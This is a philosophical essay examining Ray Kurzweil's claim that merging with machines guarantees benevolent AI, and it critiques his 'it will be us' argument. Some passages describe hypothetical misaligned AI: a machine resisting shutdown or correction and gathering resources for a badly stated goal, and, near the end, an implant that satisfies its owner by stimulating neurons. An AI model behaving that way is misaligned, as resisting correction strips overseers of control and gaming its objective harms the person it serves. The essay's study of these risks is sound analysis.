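# Ray Kurzweil's argument that merging with machines settles whether AI will be benevolent

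## Kurzweil's forecasts and the question they leave about AI goals

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and writer who forecasts that computers will match human intelligence by 2029 and that people will later merge with machines. He set out this forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024.

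The forecast raises the question of whether machines more intelligent than humans would act for our good. Many researchers treat this as the central problem of advanced artificial intelligence. Kurzweil gives it comparatively little space because he expects AI to become part of us and therefore share our values.

### From inventing to forecasting

Kurzweil came to forecasting through his work as an inventor. In the prologue to his 2005 book, he recalls deciding at five to become an inventor, discovering computers at twelve, and writing a program in the 1960s that matched high-school students to colleges. The biographical note to his magazine article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* credits teams he led with a print-to-speech reading machine, the first text-to-speech synthesizer, the first music synthesizer that could re-create the sound of a grand piano, and the first large-vocabulary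 speech-recognition system on the market.

Kurzweil says he began forecasting in the 1970s as a business tool. He had concluded that most inventions fail because of bad timing: the invention works, but the parts, prices and markets it depends on are not ready. So he modeled how fast electronics, memory and communications were improving, and designed products for the hardware that would exist when they went on sale. In the 1980s he used the same models to forecast decades ahead. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, ended with the forecast that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence some time before 2050. He found it hard to see past that point, and his 1999 book is his attempt to do so.

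Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for building the next, so the pace of improvement rises exponentially. He counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. When one technique, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, reaches its limit, another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought across 49 machines of the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Cheaper computing also attracts more investment, which shortens the doubling time further. The biological brain stays roughly as it is, and a quantity that keeps doubling will eventually overtake one that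 doesn't grow, so Kurzweil thought only the date of superhuman machines was in doubt.

Fast hardware alone does not think, and he did not suppose that it would. In the prologue to the 1999 book Kurzweil calls the software of intelligence "equally important" and proposes to get it, in part, by scanning a human brain and copying its circuitry into a computer. The result would be strong AI, his term for machine intelligence at or above the human level. (In his scheme of three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, "robotics" mainly stands for strong AI.)

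Kurzweil expects that a computer that reaches human-level intelligence "will necessarily roar past it", because it would combine human understanding with advantages computers already have: near-perfect recall of billions of facts, circuits at least a million times faster than neurons, and the ability to copy what one machine has learned directly to another. In the 2005 book, he adds that such machines could read and rewrite their own designs.

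Critics have disputed Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns at length, mostly by arguing that exponential growth in the real world levels off. That dispute is about when or whether the machines will arrive. Even if all of Kurzweil's dates are right, what the machines would do remains an open question.

### The dated predictions

The 1999 book has one chapter each for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The 2005 book isn't organized by year, but Kurzweil still commits to dates in its early chapters.

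| Date | 1999 book | 2005 book |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | A $1,000 computer performs a trillion calculations per second; supercomputers match the brain's hardware capacity | Supercomputers have the hardware to emulate human intelligence |
| 2019–2020 | A $1,000 computer roughly equals one human brain | Machines the size of a personal computer have that hardware |
| Mid-2020s | | Researchers have effective software models of human intelligence |
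| 2029 | $1,000 buys the capacity of about a thousand brains; direct neural pathways connect brains to computers | Computers pass the Turing test |
| 2045 | | The Singularity |
| 2099 | No clear distinction remains between humans and computers | Nonbiological intelligence is trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence |

The jump from one brain to a thousand between 2019 and 2029 is ten annual doublings of raw capacity. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI for 2029 is about ability. He predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. He takes a pass as the sign of intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans. He has kept to this forecast, and according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will be able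 to "do everything that any human being ..."

"Nonbiological intelligence", in the last row, is Kurzweil's name for thinking done by machines, including devices inside a person's head. He imagines nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, travelling through the brain's capillaries and exchanging signals with neurons. The nanobots' power would double at least yearly while the neurons' stayed fixed, so most of an enhanced person's thinking would eventually happen in the machinery.

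Kurzweil uses the word "Singularity" differently from the people he took it from. In a 1993 paper, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used it to mean the consequences of creating entities with greater than human intelligence, a runaway process he described as "beyond any hope of control." In chapter 1 of the 2005 book, Kurzweil defines it as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed," and he calls it the culmination of a merger between human thinking and human technology.

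The speed comes from his estimate that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He gives a figure of 20,000 years of progress in one century, and the sum comes to a little over that if the century has ten years at twice the rate of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times. (Smooth doubling would give nearer 15,000.) The merger would allow people to keep up. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his forecast that by 2045, sixteen years after the date for human-level machines, "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold by merging" with what we have created.

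### Two parties: the maker and the machine

Kurzweil's optimism does not depend on people being able to switch the machines off. In the 2001 essay, he wrote that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that people will lose the illusion that they have a hand on the plug. If so, a good outcome depends on the machines' goals.

The worry is older than Kurzweil's books. One of its sources is a 1965 passage by the British statistician I. J. Good, which Kurzweil quotes in chapter 1 of the 2005 book. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make." Kurzweil's quotation leaves out the rest of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it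 under control.

Good's condition assumes that humans and the machine are separate parties, and so do the modern versions of the worry. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the usual reasoning. People find it hard to state exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. A machine built to pursue a badly stated goal will pursue it as stated. Whatever the goal, intermediate aims such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping the goal unchanged help to achieve it. When the makers notice that something is wrong and try to switch the machine off or correct it, it resists, because either would defeat its goal. If it has meanwhile improved itself far beyond human ability, they cannot stop it.

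Every step of that argument assumes that the machine and its maker are separate parties with different interests. The argument also requires the machine to be more capable than its maker, but not malicious.

Some people expect so intelligent a machine to know better. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said of a superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values." The standard answer is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes, so a position on one does not fix the position on the other. A system could surpass every human chemist and still have only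 one final goal, to make as much of a useless compound as possible. It might understand perfectly well that people object and treat their objection as an obstacle.

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, though people on both sides of the debate sometimes read more into it. It assigns no probability to a machine having alien goals. A real machine's goals depend on how people build and train it, and some methods may make humane goals quite likely. Mitchell's remark is therefore compatible with the thesis if it is read as a bet about the systems we are likely to build. The thesis does rule out concluding that a machine is benevolent because it is very intelligent, without a further premise about where its goals came from.

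The law of accelerating returns does not establish that premise. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil measures evolutionary progress by "order", which he defines as how well information fits a purpose. In biological evolution the purpose is survival, but order can increase for any purpose. His trend lines track computing speed, memory, brain-scanning resolution and the pace of invention, not kindness. He comes close to conceding the point in the 1999 prologue, where he writes that computers as complex as a brain will have goals with implicit values and emotions, though "not necessarily the same values and emotions that humans exhibit."

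### Solving the question and dissolving it

The question of whether AI will be benevolent can be solved or dissolved. Solving it means showing how to build a reliably benevolent machine. This requires an account of what benevolence is, a method for producing it, and reasons to believe it will last as the machine grows more capable. Dissolving the question means showing that no separate machine will exist to be benevolent or otherwise. Similarly, ancient skywatchers might have asked whether the morning star would ever outshine the evening star, a question that would have dissolved once they learned that both are the planet Venus.

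Kurzweil mostly tries to dissolve the question about AI goals. On the first pages of the 1999 book, he says that humans will cease to be the most intelligent entities on the planet before the end of the twenty-first century, but immediately adds that the truth of this "depends on how we define human." In the 2005 book, he denies that any distinction between human and machine will remain after the Singularity. In one of the imaginary conversations that close its chapters, a visitor from 2004 asks a machine intelligence of 2048 about human and machine knowledge, and it replies, "We like to think of it as one civilization."

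Dissolving the question is attractive because no one has to specify human values well enough to build them into a machine, which is where the Midas problem begins. The values are supposed to come along with the people who hold them. But the argument then depends entirely on the claim that the machines and the people will be the same beings. If the machines turn out to be separate, or stay separate for long enough to matter, the question of whether they will be benevolent returns, and the argument includes no method for making them so.

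Even a complete merger would leave open what goals the merged minds would have. Kurzweil's 1999 book portrays the minds of 2099 through Molly, who began as an ordinary woman and has since merged her mind with her software assistant's. She still shares a virtual hamburger and writes symphonies to stay close to her children. In a review of the book, Fourmilab (2011) finds it "dubious in the extreme" that such beings would have motivations and goals that people today could understand, and suspects that Kurzweil had changed his mind by 2005.

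The merger also does not cover everyone, because some people will refuse the implants. They would live beside minds far beyond their own, which is the two-party situation that the critics describe. Kurzweil accepts in chapter 1 of the 2005 book that the chance to enhance oneself "does not necessarily alleviate the concern." In *The Singularity*, a talk he gave at the age of 53, he said that the machines would appear to biological humanity as "transcendent servants" that met all its material and emotional needs using a tiny fraction of their mental output. In the 2005 dialogue he expects the new intelligence to have "great respect for their biological heritage." Neither passage explains how anyone would build a machine with that respect.

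## The argument that machine intelligence will still be human

Kurzweil does have a reason to expect that respect, but it concerns what the machines will be, not how anyone should build them. He states it most briefly in chapter 8 of the 2005 book, where he writes that strong AI will be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains" and "will reflect our values because it will be us." I call this inference, from AI being part of us to AI having our values, the merger argument.

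### From "how we define human" to "it will be us"

The 1999 book treats the matter as a dispute over the word "human". Kurzweil says in the prologue that the future standing of humans depends on how the word is defined, and he predicts that "the definition of who we are" will be the main political and philosophical issue of the twenty-first century. In his chapter on 2029, Molly, a fictional woman he follows through the century, sits in on the meetings of a census commission that has to decide who counts as a person. One proposal is to count virtual people of at least human ability, but they can combine with one another or split into several personalities, so nobody can say how many there are. It seems politically necessary to require at least some biological neurons. That rule would count people who do nearly all their thinking in implants, but it would exclude George, Molly's software assistant,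 whom she finds wiser and gentler than anyone on the commission. Some machines get counted anyway by passing for human, which they treat as a bit of a game.

In Kurzweil's story, the dispute is over by 2099. Machine intelligences modeled on the human brain claim to be human, and software-based humans far outnumber those who still think with neurons. The census measures computing power instead of counting people. When the narrator, still speaking from 1999, asks Molly whether she is really the woman whose brain someone scanned, she replies that her contemporaries settled that issue at least twenty years earlier. He says she would naturally feel that way, being on the other side. "Well, everyone is," she says, and then corrects herself: not quite everyone. The question is therefore decided by a majority that has an interest in the answer.

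Kurzweil gives his reasons in the book's epilogue, where he describes merger as a stage that any technology-making species will reach unless it destroys itself first. The species models its computers partly on its own brains. It then builds them into its bodies and brains, where they replace the original organs region by region. He concludes that there is "no distinction to be made" between our descendants and their technology.

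Kurzweil repeats these two points, that the machines come from us and that they will be inside us, with less hesitation in the 2005 book. In chapter 1, he promises a world that is "still human" after the Singularity. The one quality he says will remain unmistakably human is that our species seeks to extend its physical and mental reach. In chapter 7, under the heading "Still Human?", he rejects the word "posthuman" because to be human "means being part of a civilization that seeks to extend its boundaries." He then asks where anyone who disagrees would draw the line. He asks whether a person is still human with a bionic heart, with one neural implant or two, or with ten nanobots in the brain or 500 million. He also asks whether the boundary should be 650 million, with anyone below it human and anyone above it posthuman.

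Kurzweil is right that no number of nanobots marks the boundary, but a series of small steps can't settle what to call the things at either end. Philosophers have long known this puzzle from the heap of sand. Taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, yet a heap and a single grain are different things. The same reasoning also works in reverse. Someone could start with a machine that nobody calls human and add one living neuron at a time. Since no single neuron would make it human, we would have to deny that a complete human brain is human.

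The nanobot series also begins with a person, but much of the AI that Kurzweil forecasts does not. Chapter 7 gives three ways in which nonbiological intelligence might show human feeling. Engineers might build a machine on principles learned from the brain, they might copy a particular person's mind into a computer, or people might gradually replace their biology. Kurzweil finds the gradual route the most compelling. But a machine built on general principles was never a particular person, so it is "still human" only if the definition of "human" already includes such machines.

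Also in chapter 7, Kurzweil predicts that people will accept the machines' claims to be conscious, partly because "'they' will be us". He adds that this is a political and psychological prediction, "not a philosophical argument." In chapter 8 he drops this qualification. He says in a parenthesis that he includes nonbiological intelligence derived from our civilization "as still human", and some pages later he writes the line about our values. The claim that the machines will be us, which he first used to predict public opinion, now has to support a prediction about what the machines will want.

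### Patternism and gradual replacement

Kurzweil argues that minds that begin as people would remain the same people. He calls himself a "patternist" because he thinks a person is a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time. The particular matter is unimportant, in his view, because the body keeps exchanging it. He says that neurons change all their molecules within a month, that the filaments that give a neuron its structure have a half-life of about ten minutes, and that the proteins powering the connections between neurons last about an hour. He compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water changes every millisecond.

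If the pattern is what matters, it could in principle continue in another material. Kurzweil asks the reader to imagine replacing a tiny part of his brain with an electronic equivalent. He is still there afterwards, just as people with cochlear implants are. Someone then replaces another part, and another, until no biological tissue remains. He does not disappear at any step, and no one, including him, notices him missing.

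He then raises a doubt about his own example. Suppose someone scans him in his sleep and builds an exact copy, "Ray 2", who has all his memories and acts as he does. The original Ray still wakes up the next morning, and if the technicians announce that they no longer need his old body, he "may beg to differ." So the copy is someone else, and destroying the original would kill him. Gradual replacement ends in the same state, with the equivalent of Ray 2 in existence and the old Ray gone, so Kurzweil concludes that it must also mean "the end of me". Yet ordinary biology also replaces his molecules, and rather quickly. By the same reasoning, he would constantly be giving way to someone who merely resembles the Ray of a moment ago.

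Kurzweil leaves the dilemma unresolved, saying that "despite these dilemmas" his philosophy remains based on patternism. A defender could argue that what matters is an unbroken process in which each state of a working mind produces the next. Gradual replacement has that continuity, and a copy assembled overnight arguably lacks it. But this would add a condition to patternism, since the copy has the pattern too.

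The example of Ray 2 matters for the merger argument because it shows that being the same person is different from having the same values. On Kurzweil's reasoning, Ray 2 is not Ray, but when he first opens his eyes he cares about everything Ray cares about, to the same degree. Conversely, a man who leaves the church in middle age is the same man, though he no longer wants what he used to want. If Ray 2 has Ray's values, it is because the copying was accurate, whether or not he is also Ray. To predict what a future mind will value, we should therefore ask how faithfully the process that produces it preserves values. We can do this without settling whether it is the same person.

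The thought experiment also differs from Kurzweil's forecast, which is about adding capacity. In the experiment, each new part does what the old part did, so the final mind works like the original and keeps its values almost by stipulation. Kurzweil expects the nonbiological portion of a person's intelligence to be billions of times more capable than the biological portion in the 2040s, and he asks whether people will still link their consciousness to the biological part. We can learn little about a mind that does almost all its thinking with added parts by imagining an exact substitute for each neuron.

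The philosopher John Searle objected to gradual replacement on different grounds when he reviewed the 1999 book for The New York Review of Books. As Searle describes it, Kurzweil's vision has no conflict between humans and machines because we will all soon become machines, or strictly speaking software. Searle asks which of a million copies of himself would get to vote, own his house or be married to his spouse. His main complaint is that Kurzweil confuses simulating a process with reproducing it. He thinks expecting a simulation of the brain to be conscious is as mistaken as expecting a perfect computer simulation of the stomach to digest a pizza.

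Kurzweil replies that implants already duplicate some functions of the nervous system and could take over the rest one by one. Searle thinks this reply gives up the book's main thesis, because if the hardware has to reproduce what neurons physically do, then we are not software. He accepts that some artificial hardware could be conscious if it had the brain's power to cause consciousness.

If Searle is right, no conscious being would remain to count as "us" after a person moved into a computer, and the merger argument would fail for such minds. His objection has much less bearing on how the machines would behave, since a program with no inner life could still pursue whatever goals its makers copied into it, kind or unkind.

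Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, had a related doubt. Kurzweil gave him a preliminary manuscript of the 1999 book, and the dangers it described alarmed him. In his 2000 *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Joy doubted that people who downloaded themselves into their technology would still be themselves, or even human. Kurzweil answers the first doubt with patternism and the second with the definition in "Still Human?". Joy could accept both answers and still wonder whether the downloaded people would care about the same things as before.

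### The argument in steps

Kurzweil never sets the merger argument out in order, but the passages above supply all of its parts:

1. Machine intelligence derives from us.
2. It will be inside us, as part of our bodies and brains.
3. Whatever derives from us and is inside us in this way is us.
4. Whatever is us has our values.
5. Therefore machine intelligence will have our values.

If "us" means the same thing throughout, the conclusion follows from the premises. That conclusion doesn't guarantee that the machines would be good to humans, since people who share human values are often cruel to one another. The argument also has a problem at an earlier step.

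Premise 1 is hard to deny as a claim about who will build the machines. How the designs and the data would transmit human values is a separate, causal question. Premise 2 is less secure, because Kurzweil uses "embedded" in two senses. In the sentence about our bodies and brains, he means something like an implant. In the list of defenses at the end of the same chapter, he writes that nonbiological intelligence "is and will be embedded in our societies", which is equally true of the electricity grid. The 1999 book also mentions machines that are not inside anyone, predicting that by 2029 people will be discussing the legal rights of machines, particularly those that are "independent of humans". The merger argument applies to these machines only if the looser sense of "embedded" is enough to make them us.

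Even being inside the body doesn't make something part of a person. In one of the dialogues in the 2005 book, Ray tells Molly that most of the cells in her body are bacteria in her digestive tract and that she could not survive without them. She still won't count them as part of herself, because her well-being also depends on things like her house and her car, and she doesn't count those either. Ray agrees that leaving the bacteria out is reasonable. An implant that does some of Molly's remembering has a much better claim to be part of her, but only because of what it does in her thinking.

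Most of the difficulty lies in the word "us", which must be broad enough in premise 3 to include the machines and must imply having our values in premise 4.

Suppose first that "us" means humanity and everything that descends from it. Premise 3 is then true by definition, whatever the machines turn out to be like. Premise 4 becomes the claim that whatever descends from humanity has humanity's values. This needs evidence, because descendants often reject their ancestors' values. The daughter of two pacifists may carry their genes, grow up in their house and still reject their most important conviction by joining the army. A new government can also reject the commitments of the state it grew out of. The Bolsheviks who seized power in Russia in 1917 had grown up in the empire they replaced and took over most of its land and people, but they repudiated its debts and executed the Tsar.

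Kurzweil's own family history has an example of people changing for the better. His grandfather fled Europe, and on his first return visit he was struck by how graciously the Austrians and Germans treated him. Kurzweil notes that these were "the same people who had forced him to flee in 1938." They were the same by any reasonable standard of descent or continuity, but they had treated his grandfather in opposite ways.

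Likewise, people descend from simpler organisms but have not shown much concern for them. In a dialogue at the end of chapter 6, Molly worries that the vast intelligence of the far future will regard biological humans as humans regard bacteria. The dialogue's Charles Darwin remarks that bacteria, if they could talk, would predict that humans will do as bacteria do: eat, avoid danger and procreate. They would be right about that, but it doesn't follow that humans care about bacteria. Molly admits that she has wiped away mold in which she saw artistic patterns.

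The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, quotes Kurzweil's line about values and asks, "But which of us?" He argues that one could defend unregulated nuclear weapons in the same way, since "we" build and control them and control over them must therefore reflect our values. The comparison shows that having human makers is very little evidence that a thing is safe for humans, although it is imperfect, because a bomb has no goals and nobody proposes to merge with one. Kurzweil partly agrees. In his chapter on danger, he writes of technology amplifying "our destructive nature" and gives Stalin's tanks and Hitler's trains as examples.

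If "us" instead means everyone who shares our values, premise 4 is the trivial claim that those who share our values share our values. Premise 3 then means that anything that derives from us and is inside us will share our values, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The argument is therefore circular, because nobody who doubted the conclusion would have any reason to accept the premise. For example, an engineer who has designed a brain implant with powerful intelligence of its own might worry about what it will want, and a colleague might tell her to relax because the implant is one of us. She already knows that people made it and that it will sit in a person's head, and if he means that it shares our values, he has given her no reason to believe it.

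The merger argument can seem convincing because a reader may take "us" to refer to descent from humans when accepting premise 3 and to shared human values when accepting premise 4. This is equivocation, and one way to detect it is to restate the argument without "us." "People will make these machines and put them in their brains, so the machines will have human values" may be true, but it is plainly a prediction that needs support.

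Kurzweil's definition of "human" does not show that a machine that counts as human will be benevolent. He defines being human as belonging to a civilization that seeks to extend its boundaries. This definition includes one value, a drive to expand, but that drive is a large part of what critics fear in a machine with a badly chosen goal, since gathering resources helps with almost any goal. Kurzweil looks forward to our civilization spreading outward and turning "dumb matter" into intelligent matter. A machine could do this and satisfy his definition whether or not it cared about the people living among that matter.

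In a dialogue with Bill Gates in chapter 7, Kurzweil says that a new religion should keep the old religions' respect for human consciousness. That value would make a difference to whether machines are benevolent, but his definition of "human" does not mention it, and he speaks of it as something "we'd want to keep", as though we might lose it.

### A causal reading of "still human"

Kurzweil has a better reply than any of the definitions. He could say that "it will be us" is shorthand for a set of causes and was never meant as a proof from the meaning of a word. Engineers will model the machines on human brains, the machines will learn from what humans have written, people will choose which ones to buy, and many people will carry them in their heads and use them all day. Calling the result "still human" would then mean that these ties are real and that no break separates the builders from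 what they build.

People call both Chaucer's language and today's "English", with good reason, because an unbroken chain of speakers connects the two. But we can't infer from the shared name how much of Chaucer a modern reader can follow. We have to give her a page and see. Similarly, an unbroken chain may connect us to the minds of 2099, but it would still be an open question how much of our morality those minds would recognize as their own.

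This reading fits both the concession about machine values in the 1999 prologue and the more careful passages of the 2005 book. In the list of defenses in chapter 8, Kurzweil speaks of trying to "optimize the likelihood" that future machines will share our values of liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity. He says the best method is to foster those values in society now, and he admits that this is vague and "certainly not foolproof". He expects a merged era to give way eventually to a postbiological one, and he writes that "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential" then, which he would not need to hope if machines had our values by definition.

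On the causal reading, premise 3 drops out, along with the word "us", and premise 4 becomes roughly the claim that intelligence people model on themselves and build into their lives tends to keep their values. This tendency could be strong or weak, and it could be stronger for some values than others. Curiosity might carry over easily because a curious machine learns more, while mercy might hardly carry over at all because it gives a machine no obvious advantage in ability.

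The strength of the tie would also vary between machines. An implant that helps a woman remember names, and that she can switch off, would have little chance to develop purposes of its own, and she would soon notice if it did. An implant that does most of her planning is harder to judge, because she would be using the implant to make the judgment. A system that learned from human books but runs in a distant data center might have learned a great deal about human values without adopting any of them. All three derive from us and would count as human under Kurzweil's definition, but someone deciding whether to trust one would need to know which kind it was.

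## How human values are supposed to get into the machines

On the causal reading, the merger argument is only as strong as the process that carries human values into machines. Kurzweil describes three such processes. Engineers could copy the brain, people could connect machines to their own brains, or machines could learn from what people have written. He presents all three as ways to make machines intelligent and mostly assumes that they will also transfer human values.

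Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, repeats that nonbiological intelligence should count as human because it derives from our civilization, and adds that its design will follow, "at least in part", a human-made version of a working human brain. Given that qualification, a machine whose hearing was modeled on the brain but whose goals were set by the company that built it would still fit the description.

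### Copying the brain

In chapter 6 of the 1999 book, Kurzweil compares engineers who study the brain to a company that takes apart a rival's product. He describes the brain as a proven design that took several billion years to evolve and has no copyright holder. He thought people could begin in the 1990s by freezing the brain of someone who had just died, then scanning and scraping away one very thin layer at a time to map the wiring in three dimensions. Scanners that leave the patient alive would follow. In chapter 4 of the 2005 book, he expects billions of nanobots to scan living brains from inside their capillaries in the 2020s.

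Engineers could use the scan in two ways, and the choice determines what happens to the values. They could "download" a particular person by reproducing every connection and synapse in her brain. This requires knowing how neurons process information but not how the whole brain is organized, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. Or they could use the scan to understand the brain, sampling each region until they work out its method and then writing faster software that does the same job.

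A faithful download would carry human motives, just as Ray 2 would care about everything Ray cared about. A woman's love for her brother would be copied even if no scientist could find it in her brain. This is a great advantage over programming values by hand, because nobody has to state the values first. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that people are unaware of most of the values they rely on, so they can't write them into a program. Even a shopper who listed 24 things she cares about in a product could not say exactly how elegant or safe each option is, or how much safety she would give up for elegance.

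The copy would have the donor's values, though, not those of humanity in general, so some human brains would be the wrong ones to copy. Kurzweil partly recognizes this. He mentions a psychiatrist with 226 frozen brains, all from people with schizophrenia, and calls them probably not ideal. He also says we may not want to base machine intelligence on the brain of a convicted killer, referring to a condemned man who let scientists scan his body for the Visible Human Project.

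Copying errors are another difficulty. Kurzweil expects the first downloads to be "somewhat imprecise", and he thinks people may not notice small flaws immediately, since everyone changes a little anyway. This is worrying when the flaws affect values. The woman's friends would find out within a day if the process had damaged her memory for faces, but if it had slightly weakened her remorse, they might find out only after she had done something terrible.

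A machine mind would also need a body, or a good substitute. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes how signals about touch, temperature, acid in the muscles and food in the gut enter the spinal cord at hundreds of megabits per second, and how the brain uses them to map the body's state. Kurzweil reports a growing consensus that emotions depend closely on these maps, and he infers that much of our thinking is about protecting our bodies and meeting their needs. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he warns that "a disembodied mind will quickly get depressed", and he plans to provide bodies, physical or virtual. That may work, but the designers would then choose which signals the mind receives, and therefore some of its emotions.

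Most of the brain research that Kurzweil reports in 2005 is meant to explain how particular regions work, and the case that machines would inherit human motives from it is much weaker. The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts wrote software that reproduces a large part of human hearing. It models how each region transforms sound, along five parallel paths and in real time, without simulating individual neurons. The program can pick out one speaker from background noise, which speech-recognition systems of the time could not do, but nothing in it responds differently if the speaker is calling for help.

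A team at the University of Texas built a model of the cerebellum, the region that coordinates movement, with more than ten thousand simulated neurons and three hundred thousand synapses. They tested it with a classic experiment in which a person hears a tone together with a puff of air on the eyelid. After one or two hundred repetitions, people close the eye at the tone alone, and if the tone then keeps coming without the puff, they eventually stop. After the researchers tuned it, the simulation learned and unlearned the blink in much the same way. When they removed parts of it, they got results like those from rabbits with damaged cerebellums. The modeling is impressive, but it copies the skill without the reason for it, since rabbits evolved to blink to protect their eyes and the simulation has none.

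Engineers have good reasons to prefer functional models. Kurzweil estimates that reproducing what the brain does takes about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, a thousandth of the 10<sup>19</sup> needed to simulate the finer behavior of every synapse and dendrite. In the 1999 book, he says engineers can also discard aspects of human computing that may not be useful in a machine, as long as they don't lose something valuable in the process. A company that wanted a machine to design engines would find jealousy useless, and it might well decide that pity is useless too.

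By Kurzweil's own account, the parts of the brain that a benevolent machine would need most are among the hardest to copy. He links moral judgment and emotions such as love to spindle cells, large neurons whose long fibers reach into many other regions. He counts only about 80,000 of them in a human brain, compared with 50 billion neurons in the cerebellum. Newborns have none, but the cells appear at about four months and multiply between ages one and three, when children also develop an ability to deal with moral issues. That timing is weak evidence of a link, since toddlers learn to walk and talk in the same years. Better evidence comes from brain scans, which show activity in the area containing these cells when a subject looks at her partner or hears her child crying.

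Kurzweil thinks researchers will struggle to work out exactly how spindle cells operate until they have better models of the many other brain regions the cells draw on. He also stresses that the cells do no rational problem solving. A developer who wanted only a problem solver could therefore leave them out.

Even a perfect model of how each brain region works would be more like a newborn's brain than an adult's. Kurzweil estimates that the human genome contains thirty to one hundred million bytes of unique information, and says that contact with the world makes the brain about a billion times more complex than that. Much of what an adult values must come from this later growth, so engineers who copied only the brain's general design would still have to bring the machine up for it to acquire those values.

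The timeline in Kurzweil's 1999 book also implies that machines would get some of their ability from sources other than the brain. In its chapter on 2029, researchers have decoded fewer than half of the brain's specialized regions, yet machines appear to pass versions of the Turing test. By 2005 Kurzweil was more hopeful and expected people to have the tools to model the entire brain in the 2020s. But he still planned to combine the brain's methods with techniques from other AI research, which have no human motives to pass on.

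W. French Anderson, whom Kurzweil quotes, worried about all tinkering of this kind. He imagined a bright boy who can take a watch apart and put it back together but ruins it when he tries to improve it, because he can't see the calculations that determined the strength of each spring. Kurzweil replies that tens of thousands of scientists are testing their models at each stage before going further. This answer works well for hearing and blinking, where researchers can compare the model's performance with a person's. A comparable test for a conscience is harder to design, because a machine that only imitated decency might also pass.

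### Joining the brain

A machine connected to a living person's brain doesn't need motives of its own, because the person already has them. The main question is whether the machine serves those motives or introduces different ones.

The 1999 book gives the example of patients at a French clinic whose Parkinson's disease is so advanced that they lie motionless. When a doctor throws a switch, electrodes in their brains start to stimulate two tiny overactive regions, and the patients get up, walk around and talk about their recovery. The symptoms return immediately when the doctor switches the current off. Kurzweil reports that by 2005 newer implants could receive software upgrades from outside the patient's body.

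The 2005 book also describes other devices, which pass information between brain and machine. Miguel Nicolelis and his colleagues at Duke University implanted sensors in the brains of monkeys, which learned to control first a cursor and then a robot by thought alone. Researchers have since used this approach to help paralyzed people. Ted Berger's group at the University of Southern California worked on the hippocampus, which the brain needs to store new memories. They stimulated slices of rat hippocampus millions of times, recorded the output each input produced, and put the resulting model on a chip that might one day replace a damaged hippocampus.

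The robot and the memory chip take instructions. When the monkey tries to move the robot, the robot moves, and neither device changes what the animal wants. If merging with machines meant adding only parts like these, Kurzweil would have a strong case, because a woman with a better memory and a stronger arm still wants what she wanted before, although she can do more good or harm.

In the 2006 article, Kurzweil also predicts that nanobots in about 2030 will add fast connections to the brain's hundred trillion slow ones, break existing connections by suppressing the firing of neurons, and link the brain to artificial networks. In his 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*, most of the added machinery sits outside the skull. Kurzweil writes in *How to Make a Mind* (2013), an article drawn from that book, that the neocortex, the part of the brain that builds complex ideas out of simpler ones, has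 about 300 million pattern recognizers, as many as the skull can hold. A synthetic neocortex in the cloud could have billions or trillions, and each person could have a private one, as people have private stores of data today.

The same article suggests a reason to think such an extension would keep its owner's values, though Kurzweil doesn't use it for that purpose. He says that the goals of biological brains come from pleasure and fear centers that we inherited from an older part of the brain. If so, the neocortex mainly works out how to reach those goals, and a larger neocortex would find more ways to reach the same ones. A woman who feared loneliness would have a trillion pattern recognizers working on how to find company instead of 300 million.

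But Kurzweil also says that the neocortex lets us sublimate those old drives, or redirect them toward other things. A monk and a banker have much the same pleasure and fear centers but live very differently. People have even turned drives that evolved for survival into a willingness to die for a cause. If a neocortex with 300 million pattern recognizers can redirect the old drives that far, no one can predict what one with a trillion would do with them.

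The difference between a goal and an instruction also matters once the extension does more than remember. Suppose the woman asks it to help her find a better job. It has to decide which openings to bring to mind, how much her evenings with her children should count, and when to stop looking. She has never put most of these preferences into words. Either the extension has learned them by monitoring her brain, or it is filling the gaps with criteria from its designers or its earlier training, in which case she would have the Midas problem inside her own head.

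Her engineers might try to solve this problem by connecting the extension to her pleasure and fear centers, so that it could learn directly what she likes. But the connection would carry signals both ways, and Kurzweil expects nanobots to produce the physical counterparts of emotions from within the nervous system. An extension whose only goal was her satisfaction could then achieve it by finding her a good job or by stimulating the right neurons, and it would have no reason to prefer the job.

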